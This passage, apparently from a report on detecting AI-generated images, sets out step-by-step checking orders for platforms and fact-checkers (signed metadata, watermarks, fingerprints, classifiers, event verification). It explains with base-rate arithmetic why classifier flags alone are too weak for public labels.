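Chivaran and Ni cite estimates that people share between 1.8 billion and 14 billion pictures a day on the major platforms. If nearly all of them are real, then even at the lowest estimate a detector with a false positive rate of 1.57% would wrongly flag about 28 million pictures a day, and one with a rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 1.8 million. A platform therefore shouldn't act on every kind of evidence in the same way.

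Young and colleagues check signed metadata first, then the watermark, then stored fingerprints, and treat classifiers as a last resort. A platform could adapt that order as follows:

1. Check the signed metadata as soon as the picture arrives, before resizing or compressing it. If a valid record reports the use of AI, label the picture and let viewers see the details.
2. Look for every watermark the platform can read. If there is one, label the picture "made or edited with AI", which is accurate for retouched photographs too.
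3. Compare the picture's fingerprint with those of pictures that staff have already reviewed. If there is a close match, a reviewer can confirm it and apply the earlier decision to the new copy.
4. Run a classifier on the remaining pictures, and use its scores to decide which ones people should review first.
5. If no check finds anything, add no label. Calling the picture "authentic" would be a mistake.

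Young and colleagues would skip the watermark check if the signed record is valid. A platform has good reason to run it anyway, because a fast decoder takes little compute and may find a watermark that contradicts the record. If the record describes an unedited camera photograph but the image carries a generator's watermark, a person should investigate.

The classifier shouldn't add labels by itself. In the example with a 1% base rate, only about 19% of the pictures it flags after the decoder finds no mark are AI-made, so most of the labels would be on real photographs. Jia and colleagues similarly argue that a score can be good enough to prioritise review but much too weak for a public accusation. A platform could also limit this step to pictures that are spreading quickly, where review does the most good.

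Labels based on watermarks need an appeals process as well, given the number of false flags even at a rate of 0.1%.

### A decision order for a fact-checker

A fact-checker has fewer pictures, more time for each, and a much higher base rate, because people usually send in pictures that already look suspicious. Suppose half of them are AI-made, and only 20% of those carry a mark that the available tools can read. If the decoder finds nothing, the probability of AI falls from 50% to 44%. If a classifier with the rates used above then flags the picture, the probability rises to about 97%. If the classifier doesn't flag it, the probability is still about 25%, so two negative results are a poor reason to call a picture real.

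A fact-checker can get more from each test by working in this order:

1. Search the web for earlier and better copies, and ask whoever posted the picture for the original file. An older version may reveal an edit straight away, and a better copy gives every later test more to work with.
2. Read any Content Credentials. Check who signed them and which edits they record.
3. Try the watermark checkers of several companies. If one finds a mark, look for the original to see what AI changed.
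4. Run classifiers of different kinds, and treat their answers as leads. Two classifiers built on the same encoder may repeat each other's mistakes.
5. Check the event itself, through witnesses, other photographs and details of the place.

Checking whether an event happened can matter more than testing the pixels. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) cites a fabricated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that circulated as breaking news in 2023. A reporter could have checked that story by calling people nearby, regardless of a classifier's result. Such a call would also expose a genuine photograph of an old explosion with a false caption, which no watermark decoder or classifier is designed to catch.

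When the tests disagree, the fact-checker should publish the separate results instead of combining them into one score. For example, a file with both a valid camera record and a SynthID mark could be a real photograph that someone later retouched with AI, or a generated picture with a stolen signature. An average would hide the difference between these cases, but the photographer's original file could show which one is true.
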